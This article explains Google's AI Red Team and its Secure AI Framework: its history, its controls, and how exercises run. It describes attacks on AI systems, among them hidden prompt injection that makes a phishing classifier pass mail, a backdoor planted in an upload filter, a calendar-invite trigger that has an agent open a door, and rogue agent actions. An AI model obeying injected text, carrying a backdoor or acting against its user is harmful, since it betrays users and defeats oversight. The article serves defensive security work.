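# Google's AI Red Team and the Secure AI Framework

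## Where the AI Red Team came from

Google's AI Red Team is a group of security engineers and machine-learning specialists who attack Google's AI products as a real adversary would, to find weaknesses before criminals or foreign governments exploit them. Google first described the team in detail in July 2023, a month after releasing the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), its six-part guide to securing AI systems. SAIF includes red teaming as one of several defences. Nearly all public information about the team, including its history, comes from Google.

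### Red teams and blue teams

A red team plays the attacker against its own organisation, pursuing a specific goal from start to finish, while a blue team defends. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (Daniel Fabian and Jacob Crisp, 2023), the report that introduced the AI Red Team, traces the term to the early 1960s, when the Pentagon adopted war games and simulations from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. Red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. In these exercises, someone had to think through the enemy's interests and options from the enemy's point of view.

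Computer security later borrowed the practice. In June 1997, for example, the US National Security Agency acted as the red team in Eligible Receiver 97, a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. Companies now run similar exercises. These differ from an ordinary penetration test, in which hired or in-house hackers try to break into a system while its defenders know they are coming. A red team usually gives the defenders, or blue team, no warning, and it may trick employees or walk into a building as well as attack software. The exercise therefore tests whether an intrusion is possible, whether anyone notices it, and how they respond.

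### Operation Aurora and Google's first Red Team

In mid-December 2009, Google's security staff discovered intruders in the company's network. Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022) dates the discovery to 14 December. An employee had opened a link in a message to a website that installed malware, giving the attackers access to a Google server. The attackers changed tactics faster than the defenders could keep up. The responders outgrew a conference room and took over a whole building, while staff pulled hard drives from across the campus to examine them. Google finally removed the intruders by locking every employee out of the network and resetting all passwords.

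David Drummond, then Google's chief legal officer, made the attack public on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China* (2010). He wrote that the attack came from China and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and also targeted at least twenty other large companies. A primary goal seemed to be access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, though the attackers apparently got into only two accounts and did not see the contents of any email. The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora, after a word in a file path from an attacker's machine.

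Google has since treated Aurora as the turning point in its security history. In *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, an October 2022 post, the company said it responded with a complete overhaul that included new specialised teams and billions of dollars in new investment.

According to Google's August 2022 profile of the Red Team, the team started in 2010, the same year as Drummond's disclosure. It began as a "20% project", the company's name for work that employees choose to do outside their daily duties. The profile doesn't link the team's origin to Aurora, despite the timing, and credits its growth to managers who saw how useful the early exercises were.

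Some of this work was still informal in 2012, when Fabian and a colleague ran an exercise that the colleague calls a side project in *The Google plasma globe affair of 2012*. They bought five USB plasma globes (small decorative lamps) on eBay, altered them to deliver malicious software, and got them onto employees' desks under a flimsy pretext. Somebody plugged one in. According to Android Authority, the team worked from that computer through a chain of further infections until it reached the project developing Google Glass, the company's smart glasses.

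By 2022 the Red Team was a permanent part of Google's security engineering and ran several exercises at once, on more than one continent. Its members imitated government hackers, criminals, activists and malicious insiders, including their choice of tools. That October Google featured the team in *Hacking Google*, a six-part documentary series on YouTube. The first episode covers the Aurora attack, and Episode 003 follows the Red Team.

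### What changes when the target is an AI system

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. For a large model, the training data may include much of the public internet. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that turn an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

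A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "phishing" and "legitimate" for emails. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It works from a text called the prompt, which can combine a developer's instructions, a user's question and documents the software has fetched.

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools and permission to use them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Gemini, Google's main family of models, to summarise the latest email. The model calls a mail tool, receives the message and writes the summary. The paper, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, explains that current models do not perfectly separate instructions from data, so a model can treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an order.

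Researchers had studied attacks on machine-learning systems for more than a decade, and published hundreds of papers on them, before Google announced its team. Fabian and Crisp point out that some published attacks that succeed in a laboratory fail against a deployed product, while others that look harmless against an isolated model become catastrophic once the model is part of a product with access to sensitive data. Much of the AI Red Team's job is to test what published attacks do to Google's products.

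### A separate team under the same leader

Google released SAIF on 8 June 2023. Fabian, the head of Google's red teams, and Crisp, its global head of strategic response, published their report on 19 July. SiliconANGLE's *How Google's AI Red Team is shaping the future of cybersecurity* (2023) covered it that day, and Phil Venables (2023) writes in *The Prompt* that Google released the report at the Aspen Security Forum, a conference on national security. The report lists the six tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs, the security term for how attackers behave) that matter most for AI: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning and exfiltration.

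The team is older than the report, but none of these accounts gives a founding date. Fabian and Crisp invite readers to meet the "dedicated AI Red Team" in Episode 003 of *Hacking Google*, which would mean that the team existed by October 2022. Yet Google's own summary of that episode mentions only a Red Team whose job is to hack Google from the inside, and the August 2022 profile does not mention an AI team at all. In June 2025 the Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025) referred to "two years of AI red teaming at Google", which suggests that the work began in 2023. One guess that would reconcile the dates is that members of the Red Team were already attacking AI systems in 2022 and became a team of their own some months later.

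Fabian told Help Net Security in *Google's AI Red Team* (2023) that Google wanted a separate team because attacking machine-learning systems takes deep knowledge of the technology, which the traditional red team had never needed. Few people can both break into a network and poison a model, but Google could pair people who had one skill with people who had the other.

The pairing only works if the two teams plan together, and Fabian cited his leadership of both as a sign of how closely they are aligned. Several attacks on AI require access that no outsider starts with. In a fictional example Fabian gave, the traditional team compromises an employee's computer with something like the plasma globe, and the AI Red Team uses that access to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger) in one of Google's models. Machine learning specialists working alone would have had to assume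 the break-in, while a team that knew only networks might have reached the model without knowing what to do with it.

By 2023, Fabian was also leading a privacy red team, according to slides from *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a talk by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues at the hacker conference DEF CON that year. Day-to-day leadership may be more divided, since an undated conference biography for Stefan Friedli's talk *Hacking Google* describes Friedli, who joined Google in 2019, as the leader of its red team.

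The argument from scarce skills looks somewhat weaker now than it did in 2023. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, still want security and AI expertise together wherever possible. But they also write that many attacks on AI, including prompt injection, do not require an advanced degree, and that the most important asset is an attacker's way of thinking, which most red teams already have. This is partly because the targets have changed. In their view, the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a company builds a model into a product and lets it act. An agent that can read business documents or unlock a front door is a far more attractive target than a model that only answers questions.

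Fabian was still head of Google's red teams in August 2026. They now use AI to carry out attacks as well as testing AI systems. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (2026), he urged other organisations' red teams to build their own attacking agents, starting with single steps of their manual exercises, because he expects criminals who work at scale to adopt such agents quickly.

### The team's four goals

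Fabian and Crisp describe the AI Red Team's mission as simulating the people who would attack Google's AI deployments. They set four goals under it:

1. Assess what simulated attacks do to users and products, and find ways to make both more resilient.
2. Analyse how well new AI detection and prevention features in core systems hold up, and probe how an attacker might get around them.
3. Use the results to improve detection, so that defenders notice attacks early and respond properly. The exercises also let them rehearse for a real attack.
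4. Raise awareness, so that developers who put AI into their products understand the main risks and the organisation spends its security money where the risks are.

The last goal requires persuasion, and the team appears to take it seriously. In the DEF CON slides, Brunner and colleagues give a machine-learning red team the role of "storytellers" who turn an attack into a story about what it would cost the business. A manager who would skim a list of flaws may well remember the story of how an attacker got from a lamp to a secret project.

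The goals concern what Google learns from an attack. They do not include certifying that a product is safe, and they have no targets or measures. Fabian and Crisp report "early indications" that the investment has been highly successful, and say that exercises helped the company anticipate attacks that later appeared in the world. They give no figures or examples, and Fabian told Help Net Security that he could not discuss specific exercises, so outsiders have little evidence for judging how well the team meets its goals.

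### Red teaming and adversarial testing

People in AI often use "red teaming" for any attempt to make a model misbehave. Google's security staff use it more strictly. Fabian and Crisp use it for an end-to-end simulation in which the team plays an attacker with a specific goal in a specific scenario. Adversarial testing, such as searching for prompts that make a language model give a bad answer, is narrower and suits the individual parts of a system. They want the engineers who build a product to do enough adversarial testing themselves, with red teaming as a supplement.

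Brunner and colleagues use examples to distinguish red teaming from adversarial testing. Repeatedly prompting a model to see whether it produces toxic or biased text is adversarial testing. In a red team exercise, staff might play a crime group that mounts coordinated attacks to get past the machine-learning system Google uses to block abuse. They would have to decide who the criminals are, what they want and what they can do, and then use whatever route would work, including one that never touches the model.

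This stricter usage is close to the older one in computer security, and some researchers outside Google want the whole field to return to it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that less than a year later DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever held. According to the paper, as the practice spread quickly, it narrowed to finding technical flaws in models and lost much of what security teams had learned over decades.

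Google also uses "red teaming" in more than one sense. Shi and colleagues use "automated red-teaming" for programs that attack Gemini directly in a controlled environment, without the additional safeguards of a finished product. This is closer to adversarial testing under Fabian and Crisp's definitions.

### Safety and security

Shi and colleagues also distinguish safety from security. They define safety as keeping a model's outputs in line with its developer's values and free of harmful content such as hate speech or instructions for self-harm, typically with no outside attacker involved. They define security as protecting the model from deliberate manipulation by an adversary. In their battery analogy, safety concerns how often the battery fails dramatically in normal use, while security concerns how easily somebody can make it fail from a distance.

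A language model assistant has a safety problem if it gives dangerous medical advice to a person asking in good faith, and a security problem if it reads a hidden instruction in an email and forwards the user's private messages to a stranger. The researchers note that even a perfectly safe model could follow an attacker's injected instructions, since they look legitimate to the model. Forwarding an email, for example, is an ordinary thing to ask of an assistant.

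*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), a paper from outside Google, draws a similar distinction with an example from computer networks. A sender can attach a short check value to a message so that the receiver notices accidental damage. An intelligent adversary can defeat this check by changing the message and computing a new value to match. A defence against accidents may therefore offer no protection against someone who knows how it works.

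The boundary between safety and security is less clear in practice. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get past a model's safety rules, so it involves both a deliberate attacker and a harmful output. Shi and colleagues also allow for a case in which the model itself is the adversary because its goals have diverged from the user's. The AI Red Team works on both safety and security, and its exercises can reveal security, privacy or abuse problems, depending on the product. Royal Hansen, Google's vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering, told Venables in July 2023 that the lines between safety and security were blurring and that the people responsible for each would have to work together.

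## What the Secure AI Framework asks for and where red teaming fits

In *Why SAIF?*, Google describes SAIF as an "externalization" of the framework it uses to secure its own AI. The June 2023 release consisted of a short summary of six elements and a longer guide to applying them. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can adopt the elements voluntarily. Much of the content is ordinary software security, as Techzine's *Google's Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* pointed out in 2023. Google would probably agree, since Fabian and Crisp expect most real attacks on AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats.

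### The six elements

Google gives each element a title and a paragraph in the summary, and adds more specific controls in the guide, *Secure AI Framework Approach*.

1. Expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem. An organisation starts with the protections it already has and extends them to models and training data. For example, it encrypts the data, restricts who holds the keys, and keeps an inventory of the code and datasets behind its models.
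2. Extend detection and response to bring AI into an organisation's threat universe. Security staff monitor what goes into and comes out of a generative model and look for anomalies. They also add new kinds of incident, such as a privacy violation by an AI system, to their response plans.
3. Automate defences to keep pace with existing and new threats. Attackers will probably use AI to work at scale, so defenders should use it too. An AI system can review a piece of malware for an analyst and then write a YARA rule, a pattern that lets scanners recognise the same malware elsewhere. People still make the important decisions.
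4. Harmonise platform-level controls to ensure consistent security across the organisation. A company builds protections into the platform that its product teams share, so that each team does not have to invent its own. Google does this with Vertex AI, its cloud service for building on AI models.
5. Adapt controls to adjust mitigations and create faster feedback loops for AI deployment. Teams keep testing what they have deployed and change it in response. They may update a training set, or fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples) so that it copes better with a known attack.
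6. Contextualise AI system risks in surrounding business processes. A company lists all the models it uses and assesses the risk of each use. A model that helps to make decisions about health care or finance will probably need heavier protection than one used for marketing.

The familiar methods have limits, as one of Google's own examples shows. Under the first element, Google suggests adapting defences against SQL injection to prompt injection. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, and programmers can stop it reliably by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) acknowledges that language models offer no such separation. Cleaning the input still helps, but developers cannot assume it has worked without testing the system by attacking it.

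Red teaming appears under the fifth element, on adapting controls. Google writes that "Organizations can also conduct regular Red Team exercises" to improve assurance in their AI products. The words "can also" make the exercises sound optional, but in the guide Google lists them first in its advice on this element and phrases them as an instruction.

Google at first only suggested red teaming, but its later material recommends it to everyone who builds or uses AI. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) lists red teaming as one of four "assurance controls", along with vulnerability management, threat detection and incident response. In its catalogue of AI *Risks*, Google recommends that all parties apply assurance controls to all risks, throughout development.

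### The four implementation steps

Google sets out four steps for putting SAIF into practice, and the six elements come in only at the last.

An organisation first works out what business problem the model will solve and what data it needs. A model that takes in text from the public has different security needs from one that trades stocks, and a model bought from a supplier raises different questions from one that the company trained itself. The organisation then assembles a team. Google lists nine groups that should take part, including security, legal, privacy and data science staff and the people who own the business problem, so that nobody has to add privacy or compliance at the end. The team then receives a primer on AI so that its non-technical members know enough to judge the risks. After these steps, the team applies the six elements in whatever order suits it.

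The early steps also help a red team. It can't choose a realistic goal for its attack until it knows what the system is for and which data the system can reach.

### How a finding becomes a defence

The fifth element's title mentions feedback loops, which Google explains in the guide. When a red team finds a way to misuse an AI system, the organisation should fix that flaw and use what it learned to improve its defences more widely. It should also add newly discovered kinds of attack to the training data.

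*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes how Google has extended its existing security work to AI. Threat intelligence analysts, who study real attackers, tell the red team which methods those attackers use. The red team builds test scenarios from these methods and runs them. The vulnerability management team, which scans for known weaknesses, then builds automatic tests for whatever the red team found, while the detection and response team works out what new alarms it needs. All of this work supports remediation, the permanent repair of the flaws found.

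An invented example from Fabian and Crisp can illustrate the loop. A webmail service uses a general-purpose language model to label each incoming email "phishing" or "legitimate". A phisher adds a paragraph instructing the model to label the email legitimate, in white text that the recipient can't see. If the model follows the instruction, the email arrives without a warning. Fabian and Crisp don't describe a fix, but SAIF's other documents suggest what the company might do next.

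Suppose the company's own red team gets such an email past the filter. Google lists three kinds of control against prompt injection: validating and cleaning the input, validating and cleaning the output, and adversarial training and testing. Cleaning the input is the obvious fix, since the company could delete any text hidden from human readers before passing the email to the model. Checking the output would do little here, because "legitimate" is one of the two answers the filter is supposed to give.

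The company could also use the finding to write a detection rule. Honest senders have little reason to hide instructions to a language model in their emails, so the company could raise an alarm whenever it finds such instructions and then look for related messages. It could also add emails with hidden instructions, correctly labelled as phishing, to the fine-tuning data. But the webmail service in the story uses a general-purpose model through an outside interface, so it may depend on the supplier for any retraining.

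The red team then attacks again. It might put the instruction in visible text at the bottom of a long newsletter, or inside an image, since a rule that deletes invisible text would miss both. The original email becomes an automatic test for every new version of the filter, in case a later update lets the attack work again. Fabian and Crisp also recommend that red teams retest old targets whenever they develop a new technique, since it may uncover weaknesses that earlier tests missed.

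This loop has no natural end. Grzelak and colleagues explain that a large model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a few good results provide less assurance than they would for ordinary software. Tests on a sample of inputs also can't rule out bad behaviour on an untested input that an attacker has crafted. They conclude that red teaming is even more important for AI. But a red team also tries only a sample of the possible attacks, so it can't rule out bad behaviour either.

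Their other advice handles this problem better. They suggest surrounding the model with a simple, predictable filter that engineers can test separately. For any model that can take actions, they also suggest a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the model can do even after an attacker has fooled it.

Grzelak and colleagues describe in general terms how Google means the loop to work. They do not follow a real finding from attack to repair, or give figures for how long repairs take and how often they survive a second attack, so outsiders cannot tell how well the loop works.

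### One tool among several

Fabian and Crisp call red teaming "only one tool in the SAIF toolbox". They name several others that an organisation needs for a safe deployment:

- penetration testing
- vulnerability management
- quality assurance, which checks that a product works as intended
- security auditing, which checks whether the required protections are in place
- a secure development lifecycle, which builds security checks into each stage of writing software.

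They also treat automated adversarial testing as a foundation of SAIF.

A red team pursuing one goal may miss weaknesses unrelated to that goal. Scanners check far more of a system but mostly find known flaws. According to Grzelak and colleagues, handling common flaws automatically lets red teams concentrate on new and unusual attacks. A company that skips this routine work could easily spend an expensive red team exercise finding missing updates.

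Fabian and Crisp acknowledge that some attacks on AI have no simple fix, so finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a repair. They add that traditional measures, such as locking down access to systems and models, can greatly reduce the risk from many attacks, especially data poisoning and backdoors.

### The risk map and the self-assessment

The six elements do not match particular controls to particular threats, but Google has since published a risk map that does, on a website dedicated to SAIF. The *SAIF Map* divides AI development into four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. An interactive tour, the *SAIF Risk Map*, covers 15 risks and shows where each one enters the process, where somebody might notice it, and where an organisation can reduce it.

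Data can be poisoned before a company collects it. Staff may notice while filtering the data, or only later, when the finished model behaves strangely. The best defences come early, through cleaning the data and controlling who can change it. Prompt injection has no comparable point of entry, and Google treats it as inherent in AI models.

Google also divides the risks by who can act on them. Model creators train or develop models, and model consumers use them to build products, though a company may be both.

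| Who can reduce the risk | Risks |
|---|---|
| Model creators | Data poisoning, unauthorised training data, model source tampering, excessive data handling |
| Creators and consumers | Model exfiltration, model deployment tampering, prompt injection, model evasion, sensitive data disclosure, inferred sensitive data |
| Model consumers | Denial of service, model reverse engineering, insecure integrated components, insecure model output, rogue actions |

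This map includes all six attacker tactics from the July 2023 report, sometimes under other names. Adversarial examples, for instance, come under "model evasion". The map also covers risks beyond the AI Red Team's list, some of which don't involve an attacker. A company that trains a model on data it had no permission to use has a legal problem, which an audit is more likely to find than a simulated attack is.

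Curry and Beanish sort SAIF's 24 controls into six groups. Four of the groups match the areas of the map, and the other two are assurance and governance. Google lists which controls address which risks, but it omits assurance and governance controls because it wants organisations to apply them everywhere. Red teaming is an assurance control, so it does not appear beside any single risk.

In October 2024 Google added a questionnaire, now called the Risk Self Assessment. Adkins and Venables (2024) presented it in *SAIF Risk Assessment* as a way to turn a conceptual framework into a checklist. A company answers 13 questions on topics such as its training data, access controls and use of agents. The company immediately gets a report that separates the risks it still faces from those it has reduced, with suggested controls for each.

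Google's *Risk Self Assessment* has only one question about attacking the system, which is whether the company performs adversarial testing and training. The answer bears on five of the 15 risks, including prompt injection. None of the questions mentions a red team, and a company could answer yes whether it spent an afternoon typing hostile prompts or ran a campaign for months. A newer version for agents, the *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, is a little more specific and asks whether the company has tested how its agent handles prompt injection. Google offers the original questionnaire "for informational purposes only" and does not collect the answers, so a good report does not show that anyone has checked them.

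### Principles for agents and SAIF 2.0

The 2023 summary does not mention AI agents. Google addressed them in May 2025, when Díaz and colleagues identified two main dangers and proposed three principles. The dangers are rogue actions, which an agent takes against its user's wishes or interests, and the disclosure of sensitive data.

- Agents must have well-defined human controllers. An agent has to distinguish its user's instructions from any other text it reads, and ask for explicit confirmation before a critical or irreversible step, such as a large payment.
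- Their powers must have limits. A research agent should not be able to change financial accounts. Permissions should also fit the task of the moment, so that an agent helping with creative writing cannot delete files.
- Their actions and planning must be observable. The system should securely log what the agent received, which tools it used and what it produced, along with its intermediate reasoning where possible.

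Díaz and colleagues recommend enforcing these principles with both fixed rules and the model's own judgement, because they trust neither alone. Fixed rules don't adapt to context and can make an agent useless, while prompt injection can corrupt the model's judgement.

The principles would matter a great deal if the phishing filter became an agent that could also answer emails. A hidden instruction might still fool the model, but the agent would need its user's approval before doing anything drastic, and the log would help investigators reconstruct what happened. A red team could test each protection separately, for example by trying to trigger a payment without the user's approval.

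Díaz and colleagues were describing an aim, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that Google calls their paper an "aspirational framework". Kotsovinos and Flynn reported in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (October 2025) that security features based on the principles were "rolling out across Google agents", but they did not name the agents or say how far the work had got.

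Kotsovinos and Flynn announced SAIF 2.0, which extends the framework to agents and adds a second risk map for them. *Focus on Agents* traces an agent's work from its first input, through reasoning and tool use, to the answer on the user's screen. Google attaches three controls to the map, one for each principle, and assigns all three to model consumers. A company that builds a product around a model therefore has much of the responsibility for restraining it, even if the company had no part in training the model.

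The agent map also covers delayed attacks. In one of Google's examples, an attacker hides a rule in a calendar invitation, and the agent opens the user's front door when the user later says an unrelated word. A test that stopped after the agent had read the invitation would miss the attack.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

Google has also handed part of SAIF to an industry group. Adkins and Venables announced the Coalition for Secure AI on 18 July 2024 in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. According to Google, the founders included Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and PayPal. By October 2024 the coalition had 35 industry partners and three technical workstreams on securing the software supply chain for AI, preparing defenders, and governing AI risk.

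The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) and a press release from its parent organisation, the standards consortium OASIS Open, both say the transfer of Google's SAIF material was announced on 16 September 2025. Google announced SAIF 2.0 three weeks later and listed the donation as part of the new version. Some accounts date the transfer to 2024, probably because they confuse it with the founding of the coalition.

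Google donated the data behind the risk map, and the coalition now publishes its own version and plans to keep updating it as threats change. Other companies can therefore help decide which risks belong on that map. The coalition had already issued separate principles for secure agents in July 2025.

### A framework without a pass mark

Google still calls SAIF "a conceptual framework", and organisations adopt it voluntarily. It recommends "regular" red team exercises but does not specify how often to hold them, who should carry them out or how hard the testers should try. It also does not define a failed exercise or specify what should follow from one. A company could run a single weak exercise, ignore the results and still say it follows SAIF.

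Other organisations can set stricter rules than SAIF, which only recommends red teaming. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, has drafted a control for generative AI services that refers to SAIF's red teaming control. Under the draft, any new AI model that a company considers for production "MUST" go through formal red teaming and a quality review before release.

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the best-known American framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. NIST asks organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, to evaluate and document their security, and to involve assessors who did not build them. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends red teaming against attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning. NIST's framework is more explicit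 about documentation and independent assessment than SAIF's six elements, but it also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

Google presents the frameworks as compatible. When it launched SAIF, Google said it was helping to develop both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. As evidence of Google's good governance, Curry and Beanish cite the ISO/IEC 42001 certification of Google Cloud and the Gemini app, and an outside assessment of Google Cloud's AI against NIST's framework. They mention no outside assessment against SAIF.

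Google argues for flexibility because the risk depends on how AI is used. *SAIF in the real world*, by Chuvakin and Stone, describes SAIF as an "umbrella framework" that organisations can map to other standards, and compares three invented products. Boardy is an internal chatbot that helps new employees navigate company documents. Speaky is a public chatbot on the internet. SupportBot 3000 is an agent that can cancel customers' orders and buy replacements. Prompt injection can affect all three, but the risk is higher for Speaky than for Boardy, and highest for SupportBot 3000 because its actions have real-world consequences.

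A single pass mark would therefore be too strict for Boardy or too lenient for SupportBot 3000, and it would soon be out of date as attackers improved. These are good reasons not to impose one mark on everybody, but a company can still set its own mark for each product before an exercise begins. In SAIF's sixth element, Google already asks companies to match each use of AI to the risk they will tolerate. Companies could decide at that point which successful attacks would delay a launch, but Google does not ask them to. Curry and Beanish write that Google's AI Red Team looks for weaknesses before products are released, but they do not say whether its findings can delay a release.

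## How an AI Red Team exercise runs

SAIF recommends red team exercises but doesn't describe one. Fabian has given the fullest descriptions, in articles and interviews since 2023. The team invents an attacker, works out how that attacker would reach a goal inside Google and carries out the attack under strict rules. Afterwards it reviews the attack with the defenders and the system's owners. Fabian's fictional case, in which a compromised employee leads to a backdoored model, is the nearest thing to a public example of the whole sequence. He told it in a few sentences, but his other accounts make it possible to fill in the steps.

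### Inventing the attacker

An exercise begins with a profile of who the attacker is, what they want, why they want it and what they can do. In Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk's *Google expert reveals*, a podcast interview, Fabian explained that the team keeps to this profile throughout. A team playing a small-time criminal should presumably avoid methods that only a government could afford, even if someone on the team knows them. Fabian also pointed out that attackers look for the easiest way to reach their goal, as state-sponsored hackers do because they have bosses and performance reviews. The red team has to look for the easiest way too.

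The profile draws on threat intelligence. Fabian and Rosenblatt name as sources Mandiant (a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins), the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, and the Trust and Safety staff who test for abusive content. Google DeepMind contributes research on new attacks. Fabian told Help Net Security in 2023 that intelligence about attacks on AI was "still a bit scarce", so the team added its own view of what attackers might target in future. In August 2026, Fabian wrote that there was still little concrete intelligence on the agents attackers were building.

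Relying on judgement is risky because the people who design the attack are also guessing which attacks matter. If they guess wrong, they could produce a convincing exercise about an attack that never happens. The team tries to reduce this risk by following new research and checking where Google is adding AI to its products, which helps it separate practical attacks from theoretical ones.

In the fictional case, the attackers are a criminal group that wants to upload banned material to a Google service, where a model labels each upload "safe" or "unsafe". The group is patient and good at breaking into networks. It wants to plant a backdoor that makes the model label any upload "safe" if it contains a mark known only to the group.

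### Turning research into a working attack

In a traditional exercise, the team can usually start exploiting a suspected flaw right away. Fabian told Help Net Security that machine learning exercises often need more research first to work out how a theoretical attack would apply in practice. A published attack may assume that the attacker can read the model's weights or send it unlimited queries, but a real product may hide the weights, limit queries, and filter inputs and outputs.

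For the upload filter, the team would need to know where Google stores the model, who can change it and how often Google retrains it. Retraining might erase the backdoor, and a routine quality check might expose it. The team couldn't settle these points from research papers, because they depend on how Google runs this model.

The team then builds its tools. Fabian described this on Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk as ordinary software development with a lot of debugging. The team also has to make sure that an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) has no harmful side effects, such as crashing Google's systems.

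### Getting in and reaching the model

A criminal group outside Google can't edit the filter, so the traditional Red Team goes first. In Fabian's example, it uses something like the USB plasma globes of 2012, which he described on the podcast. The team put a small chip in each globe so that a computer would recognise it as a keyboard. When somebody plugged the globe in, the chip typed about 150 characters in roughly a tenth of a second, enough to download and install malicious software. The team had used LinkedIn to find employees who had recently reached five years at the company, and sent them the globes as anniversary presents, which Google's own headquarters delivered.

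The team spends much of its time waiting for somebody to plug in the lamp or click the link, and may then discover a bug in its own code and have to start again. Fabian estimated that at most 5 to 10% of a hacker's attacks succeed, though he was describing hacking in general, not attacks on AI specifically. He said that the team still learns something about the system from each failed attempt.

The employee who plugs in the globe probably has no access to the upload filter, so the team would have to search the employee's computer for passwords, use them to reach the account of an engineer who works on the filter, and move from there to the system that trains or stores the model. The AI Red Team could then add the backdoor. Finally, someone would add the secret mark to a harmless test file that the filter normally blocks and upload it to see whether it got through.

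If the team stopped once it had access to the model and only reported that a backdoor was possible, the exercise would be quicker, but Google wouldn't learn whether its checks would have caught an altered model before it went into use.

### The rules of engagement

The red teams work under written rules of engagement that new members must read, unlike real attackers, who can ignore the law. Fabian and Rosenblatt say the AI Red Team has few constraints on what it can target but strict ones on how it behaves.

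Exercises may only involve systems, services and devices that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. Google has no right to break into anyone else's computers, but the rule limits what the exercises can test, because real attackers often get in through a supplier. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an intrusion at a software company in which an AI coding assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. The attacker then spread a worm, a self-copying program, through about 100 of the company's code repositories. Google's team could imitate most of that attack with a package of its own, but it couldn't tamper with a public software library to see whether the people running it noticed.

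The team also can't coerce, bribe or threaten people, and Fabian told the podcast that physical attacks are forbidden. Criminals sometimes bribe employees, and the red teams can still play a malicious insider, presumably by starting the exercise with an employee's access.

The team may not access real customer data during an exercise, even when it finds a flaw that would expose that data. It attacks synthetic accounts and tries hard to make them believable. For an exercise with a victim in a particular country, Fabian said, the team would ask someone to create a test Gmail account there, from a local IP address. Google's defenders use such details to judge whether an attack is real, so an unconvincing account would spoil the test.

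Finally, the team has to keep a detailed log of everything it does. Fabian and Rosenblatt give the log three uses:

- It provides a record that others can audit, which protects live systems and data as well as the team members themselves.
- It helps the defenders distinguish the exercise from a real attack.
- It lets both sides compare what the team did with what the defenders noticed.

### Comparing notes with the defenders

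Google's August 2022 profile of the traditional Red Team describes two types of exercise. Most exercises test detection, and defenders who notice something suspicious can look up the team's actions at any time and quickly confirm that it is an exercise. This keeps them from spending days investigating colleagues while a real intruder is at work. Other exercises test the whole response, and the defenders must identify the attackers, isolate them and force them out.

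According to the profile, safety measures can make an exercise less realistic. Senior engineers oversee every exercise, and the team may give up some realism to document each action properly. This probably makes the team slower than real attackers.

For the upload filter, the log might show that the globe ran its commands on a Monday, and that the team entered the engineer's account on Thursday and altered the model a week later. If the defenders noticed the strange login but missed the altered model, Google would learn, even if the final upload failed, that its alarms worked better for accounts than for models.

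The comparison also shows how long the defenders took, which matters more as attackers adopt AI. An attacker's agent may finish its work before an analyst has read the first alert. Fabian wants red teams to find out whether defenders can tell a malicious agent from the legitimate ones employees use, and whether their countermeasures have to wait for a person's approval. The attacking agents he recommends would test both properly, which a red team typing every command by hand can't do. He expects that after a handful of exercises a team could connect these agents to simulate a complete attack.

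### Why a failed attempt proves little

A conventional exploit usually works every time against the same software version. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that attacking AI is closer to social engineering, the security term for tricking people. The attacker tries to persuade a model to break its rules or act against its user. A model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails at first may succeed on a later try with the same words. Attackers can also vary the words until they find where the model starts to misbehave.

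Repeating an attack can greatly improve its chance of success. If each try has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that 50 tries all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The attacker therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|
| 5% | 92% |
| 2.5% | 72% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

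Even if an attack's success rate falls from 5% to 2.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 attempts still has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tries the original 5% attack only five times has a 77% chance of seeing it fail every time.

The tries may not be independent. If the attack always works on 5% of users' accounts and never on the rest, perhaps because of their settings, then 50 tries on one account are no better than one. A real attacker may also do better than the formula's estimate by learning from each failure. But every try also gives the defenders another chance to notice. If each one had a 2% chance of raising an alarm, 50 tries would raise at least one alarm about 64% of the time. A red team therefore needs to record whether it succeeded, how many attempts it made, and how many of them the defenders saw.

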